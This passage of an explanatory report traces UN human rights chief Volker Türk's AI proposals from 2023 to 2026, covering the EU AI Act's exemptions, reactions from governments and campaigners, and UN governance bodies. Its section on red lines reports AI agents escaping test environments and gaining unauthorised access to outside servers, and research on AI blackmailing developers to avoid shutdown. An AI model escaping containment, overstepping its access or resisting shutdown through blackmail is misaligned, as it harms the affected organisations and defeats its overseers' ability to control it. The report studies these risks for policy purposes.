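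The exceptions for facial recognition depart further from Türk's position. Police may search live footage to find missing people, victims of crimes such as trafficking, and suspects in listed serious crimes, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. They normally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority. These conditions limit how often police can scan a crowd, but each search still covers everyone who walks past the camera. Searches of recorded footage fall under the rules for high-risk systems instead of the ban.

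The national security exemption also weakens the Act's other provisions. An intelligence agency that builds a facial recognition database exclusively for national security falls outside the Act, so even the ban on scraping does not apply to it. Türk had also objected to exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The Act comes closer to meeting that objection, since it classes many systems used in those areas as high-risk, although authorities can keep their entries in the EU's register of high-risk systems from the public.

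### What the 2026 amendments changed

The bans in the original Act have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament. The amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 did not loosen any of them. The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material and does not change the national security exemption.

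The EU has moved the starting date of its rules for high-risk systems used in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. This delays the rights impact assessments by 16 months. The amendments also let organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and require the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to produce a questionnaire template. These changes will save work but could encourage form-filling. The amended article does not add the participation by affected people that Türk had asked for.

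Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Türk had warned that these bodies would have a "pivotal function" under the Act. He was right that much would depend on them, though he was worried about secrecy and unequal access rather than lateness.

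Bachelet and Türk had recommended keeping high-risk or unlawful systems out of use until safeguards were ready, but the EU's delay lets such systems stay in use before the safeguards apply. For another year, a police force can therefore use a crime-prediction tool that falls just outside the ban without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply to it.

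## How the proposals were received and what followed

Türk's warmest supporters were digital rights campaigners, many of whom already agreed with him. A month before his July 2023 speech, Amnesty International's *Global: Companies must act now* (2023) had urged developers of generative AI to begin human rights due diligence "before it's too late".

### Campaigners

On 28 July 2023 the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi) sent Türk a message of support, its *Statement in Support of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023). Just over 50 organisations and individuals signed it, including Amnesty International, the World Wide Web Foundation and the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre. Women's organisations were well represented. According to AUDRi's announcement, the signatories came from countries including Kenya, Chile, Indonesia and Albania.

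The signatories endorsed Türk's main points, including banning or suspending systems that cannot comply with human rights law. They also credited him with calling for a UN-convened global agreement on AI regulation, though he had only suggested that governments explore an international advisory body.

That autumn, campaigners cited Türk against EU governments in the final talks on the AI Act. On 29 November, 15 organisations wrote to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. In Access Now's *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), they said that the UN's human rights office and the EU's data protection authorities all wanted more regulation of AI in policing, migration and national security.

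EDRi and more than 50 other organisations sent a blunter letter on 8 December. They contrasted the High Commissioner's support for the European Parliament's bans with what they called member states' "extremist demands" on behalf of the police. They also accused governments of trying to let companies export banned systems outside the EU, where the Act would not protect people from their use.

Türk's office made him useful to the campaigners, because governments could dismiss a digital rights group as a lobby more easily than they could the UN's senior human rights official. Even so, the governments kept most of the exceptions they wanted.

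### Governments

On 14 July 2023, two days after Türk's speech, the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 53/29, on new technologies, without a vote. Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea sponsored it. Diplomats usually negotiate these texts for weeks, so the resolution was probably not a response to the speech.

The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023) has a lot in common with Türk's proposals. In it, states agreed on the need to protect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems and drew attention to impact assessments, human oversight and effective remedies. They also wanted developers to use representative training data and audit it for bias, and people to be able to get an adequate explanation of decisions made with the help of AI.

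But the resolution does not repeat Türk's call for bans or suspensions. The closest it comes is a preamble clause stressing that "certain applications" of AI present "an unacceptable risk to human rights". The clause does not name these applications or tell states what to do about them.

The Council made its firmest requests to Türk's office, OHCHR. It asked for a report on the UN's existing human rights work on technology and the gaps in that work. It also asked OHCHR to expand its expertise, advise governments that requested help, and consult experts on how technology companies apply the UN Guiding Principles.

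China and India disassociated themselves from the consensus on the resolution, though neither demanded a vote. China's representative objected to "controversial content", according to AFP's report *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* (Manila Bulletin, 2023). The US ambassador called the resolution a step forward, and her British counterpart spoke of governments using technology to curtail free expression and privacy.

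Eight months later, in March 2024, the UN General Assembly came much closer to Türk's position when it unanimously adopted a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. The Assembly asked states and others to avoid or stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to people's rights. The first condition is almost the same as the test in Türk's speech. The second goes further and resembles Bachelet's separate recommendation on high-risk systems. Bachelet had used similar language in 2021, so the credit is not Türk's alone, but he had helped keep the idea under discussion.

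In ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights*, nine civil society groups welcomed the clause and noted that getting such language into UN texts had been "an uphill battle". They also pointed out that the resolution is not binding, has no enforcement mechanism and leaves out military AI. They wanted states to go on to ban particular technologies, such as software that claims to detect a person's emotions or gender.

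### Companies, EU negotiators and the press

There is little sign that AI companies publicly replied to Türk's 2023 proposals. However, he held talks with OpenAI, Meta and Google in Silicon Valley in February 2024, and staff from Microsoft, Apple, Anthropic and others attended events where he spoke, according to Axios' *"Extremely concerned": UN official warns Silicon Valley execs of AI dangers*. Türk told the companies that they already had obligations under the Guiding Principles and needed to apply them. Axios added that a long effort to turn the Principles into a binding treaty had not succeeded.

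The article includes no response from the companies. Türk said that elections were on their minds, but that he did not have the data to know whether they were doing enough. Their willingness to meet him and their silence are both weak evidence that they agreed with him, since he could not fine them and they had little to lose by listening.

EU negotiators do not seem to have publicly answered his November letter either. The final text of the AI Act shows which of his requests they turned down, but not whether they considered his reasons. His speech did not draw much direct criticism either. China's remark about controversial content comes closest, but it was about the resolution.

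Press coverage before 2026 mostly repeated what Türk had said, when it mentioned him at all. The Axios interview was one of the few reports to test his argument. AFP's report on resolution 53/29 left him out. It also called the resolution the Council's first look at the development of AI, although the Council had commissioned work on AI and privacy years earlier. On 28 July 2023 the Institute for Human Rights and Business complained in a commentary, *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?*, that human rights had not featured prominently in efforts to govern AI. Though written by specialists, the commentary discussed the UN Secretary-General's speech on AI of the previous week but not Türk's of 12 July.

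### From an advisory body to the Global Dialogue

The institute did discuss the speech that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, gave on 18 July 2023 at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres mentioned that the High Commissioner was alarmed by signs that AI can worsen bias and discrimination and enable "new levels of authoritarian surveillance". This was one sentence in a speech mainly about peace and security.

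Guterres also announced that he was convening a High-Level Advisory Board on AI, which would report on options for global governance by the end of the year. The idea probably did not come from Türk, who had suggested an international advisory body only six days earlier. Guterres had already suggested a similar body for the Global Digital Compact, and he was already setting up the board when he announced it.

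Türk's plan was also much narrower. It dealt with regulating especially risky technologies under human rights law, while Guterres asked his board how the world should govern AI. Guterres also welcomed calls for a new UN agency, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Türk had not asked for any power of inspection.

The UN then followed Guterres's plan, but more cautiously than he had hoped:

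| Date | Step | Connection with Türk's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Guterres sets up the High-level Advisory Body on AI | Also advisory, but with a broader task |
| September 2024 | The body publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* | Shares his view that companies should not govern AI alone |
| September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact | Commits states to a digital space that respects human rights |
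| June 2026 | The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns of catastrophic harm | Assesses evidence rather than laws |
| 6–7 July 2026 | Governments hold the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva | Türk takes part; human rights is one subject among several |

In the final report, which UN Brazil has republished, the advisory body argued that governments could not leave AI to "the whims of markets alone". It also observed that nobody understands the inner workings of AI well enough to control it fully. The experts called for new tools for global cooperation, according to Daily Sabah's *AI development cannot be left to whims of markets alone* (2024), but did not propose the sort of agency Guterres had mentioned.

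The Compact and the wider Pact for the Future then gave the UN its mandate to work on AI governance, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The scientific panel warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, either by itself or because people misuse it. The panel also found that AI was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt.

Türk supported these institutions as they took shape. In July 2025 he spoke of a "window of opportunity" and said the coming months would bring critical decisions, including on new UN mechanisms for AI (UN News, 2025). By the time of the Global Dialogue a year later, human rights advocates wanted more than discussion. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* called for "coordinated, measurable commitments" and for governments to recognise that companies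 with the most consequential systems have responsibilities they cannot meet through self-regulation.

None of the new bodies does quite the job Türk described in 2023. The panel studies the science, and the Dialogue, a meeting of governments and others, has no power to make rules. OHCHR still does much of the work of explaining what human rights law requires of AI.

### How Türk's position developed

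In the Silicon Valley interview of February 2024, Türk was still talking about harm to identifiable groups. He worried that generative AI and social media would together spread false images and stir up fear of immigrants and LGBTQ+ people before that year's elections. He also criticised the developers as people with their own prejudices and "no global view of the world".

Türk used a more dramatic image on 24 November 2025, when he told the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights in Geneva that AI systems could become "a modern-day Frankenstein's monster" without proper safeguards and regulation. AFP's story, published in The Financial Express as *UN rights chief warns over generative AI* (2025), opened with that image, but he listed familiar threats to privacy, political participation, free expression and work.

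Türk spent much of the speech on corporate power in general. He said it was "worrying" that some governments were rolling back laws requiring companies to respect human rights, according to UN News' *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge*. He also announced a helpdesk where governments, companies and civil society could get advice on business and human rights, and he backed negotiations on a binding treaty. These measures would strengthen the voluntary framework that Axios had judged inadequate.

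Türk used the monster comparison again in February 2026, when he attended the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, but with a slightly different meaning. In an interview with Sharma (2026), *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*, he compared AI developers to people who make something "that you don't control anymore". His example was still a harm that had already happened, the spread of hate speech against the Rohingya on social media in Myanmar. This partly explains a remark about social media that he had left unexplained in his July 2023 speech.

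In the same interview he compared AI with medicines, which companies test for a long time before selling them. He wanted AI companies to assess a product's effects on human rights when they design, launch and market it. The comparison supports checks before release, but a drug company tests a medicine for a particular illness, while a chatbot's developer cannot list everything people will do with it.

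OHCHR's legal work continued along the same lines as in 2023. On 18 June 2026 the office published a report on what human rights law requires of states throughout the life cycle of an AI system, centred on due diligence, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. A year earlier, a separate group of UN experts had told the Human Rights Council that states were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding laws on AI. The experts found these laws fragmented, with broad exceptions and little involvement of civil society, ReliefWeb reported.

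### The second term

Türk won his second term in July 2026 despite opposition. The United States tried to postpone the decision and lost by 63 votes to 27. Russia then proposed extending his appointment by only 81 days, to the end of the year, and lost by 71 to 19. Earlier High Commissioners had received extensions of two years at most, according to KAS, a German political foundation.

The United Nations' *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights* does not list AI among the reasons governments gave for their positions on Türk's reappointment. The US delegate complained of "classic UN cronyism", and Russia argued that the next Secretary-General should be free to choose a High Commissioner. Brunnstrom (2026), in *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning*, linked the opposition to Türk's criticism of Russia's war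 in Ukraine and Israel's conduct in Gaza, and to his calls for investigations into deaths in US immigration custody. China voted for him, although it had disassociated itself from the Council's 2023 resolution on technology. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what governments think of his ideas on AI.

The US government's attempt to stop Türk's reappointment may still affect his work on AI. The United States threatened to reassess its funding for the UN, and OHCHR depends heavily on voluntary contributions. Many of the leading AI companies are also American, so Türk now needs that government's cooperation.

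### Existential risk and red lines

At the opening of the Human Rights Council's 63rd session on 7 September 2026, Türk warned that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. In *HRC63*, Türk (2026) called for "cast iron guarantees" on safety and security, independent verification, and closer industry cooperation on security. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines. He did not list the red lines, but he said that AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off is "too powerful".

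Both examples had a basis in recent events. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Katanich reported that the agents ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full access to one. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic had said that its Claude model escaped from tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Gizmodo also traced the blackmail example to research that Anthropic had published in 2025. Türk did not explain how such failures could endanger humanity. His spokeswoman mentioned damage to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. Such damage would be very serious but falls well short of extinction.

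This was a change from 2023. In July of that year Türk had asked whether anyone could operate a system without violating human rights, and most of his examples involved police, courts and other authorities using AI against people. In 2026 he also asked whether a system was too powerful to be safe in anyone's hands. If a model escapes from a test and is caught within minutes, it may have violated nobody's rights, so the 2023 standard would barely apply, but under the newer one the escape itself would be a reason to stop.

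The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) made a similar point about the EU's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI but no capabilities. The article was better analysis than most of the coverage in 2023, though it wrongly reported that Türk had named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He had spoken only of "a handful of men" with almost unlimited power over AI. The article also noted that others had called for red lines before him. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including 10 Nobel laureates, had asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, and a year later governments had not done so.

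Türk returned to his earlier concerns in the same speech, asking governments to consider what AI does to employment practices, democracy and the environment. He also called for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement, after reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before. He had named lethal autonomous weapons as a possible danger in his July 2023 speech.

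A week later he set out his requests in an open letter to governments and AI developers. He called self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and asked the countries that host frontier AI companies to make those companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he also asked the governments to verify what the systems can do. He wanted the United States and China to align their approaches so that competition between them would not lower standards. He had already called for due diligence and expressed distrust of self-regulation in 2023, while the incident reports and capability tests suit the newer danger.

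This time some industry leaders were publicly asking for similar things. In an essay published two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should allow enough time for safeguards as they develop AI. He also called for outside evaluation of models and cooperation between governments, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI expressed agreement. Türk welcomed Amodei's proposal but said that governments had to regulate as well.

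More than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. This went further than the requests reported from Türk's letter, which would let development continue under closer supervision.
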